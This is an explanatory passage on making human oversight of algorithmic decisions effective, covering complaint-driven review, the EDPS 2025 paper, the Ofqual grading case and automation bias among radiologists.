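Human review may be easiest to justify in practice when it starts with a complaint. Staff who check every decision have to find the few bad ones, while a driver whose account has been closed already knows that something is wrong and often has the facts to prove it. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower share would justify giving people a review.

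This kind of review helps only people who ask for one. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. A company that closes a driver's account should therefore mention the review in the message announcing the closure.

Another argument for oversight does not depend on accuracy. Green accepts that officials should respond to people's individual circumstances and that some decisions need ethical judgement as well as prediction. A person who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want somebody to listen to them and answer for the result, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than a human would.

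In its 2025 paper, the EDPS shares many of Green's doubts but focuses on improving oversight. It calls oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. This is a higher standard than Article 14 of the AI Act, which a company can meet by giving a suitable person the power to override, even if the overrides do no good. The paper does not interpret the law, so companies do not have to meet its standard.

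The first condition for human override is real authority. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades when students could not sit their exams, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. Staff can also lack authority in practice if they fear the consequences of an override that turns out badly.

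Even expert overseers need enough time and an interface that encourages them to think. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists were much less accurate, regardless of their experience. The EDPS therefore recommends showing how confident the system is and explaining how it reached its result.

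The system should detect cases it cannot handle, such as a benefit application with contradictory income records, then stop and pass them to a human. The EDPS warns that organisations often assume their systems will do this without building it in.

Even a well-designed handover process will not start if the software's data lack the relevant fact, such as the school fair or a courier's unrecorded illness. The people who know such facts need to be able to start a review themselves.
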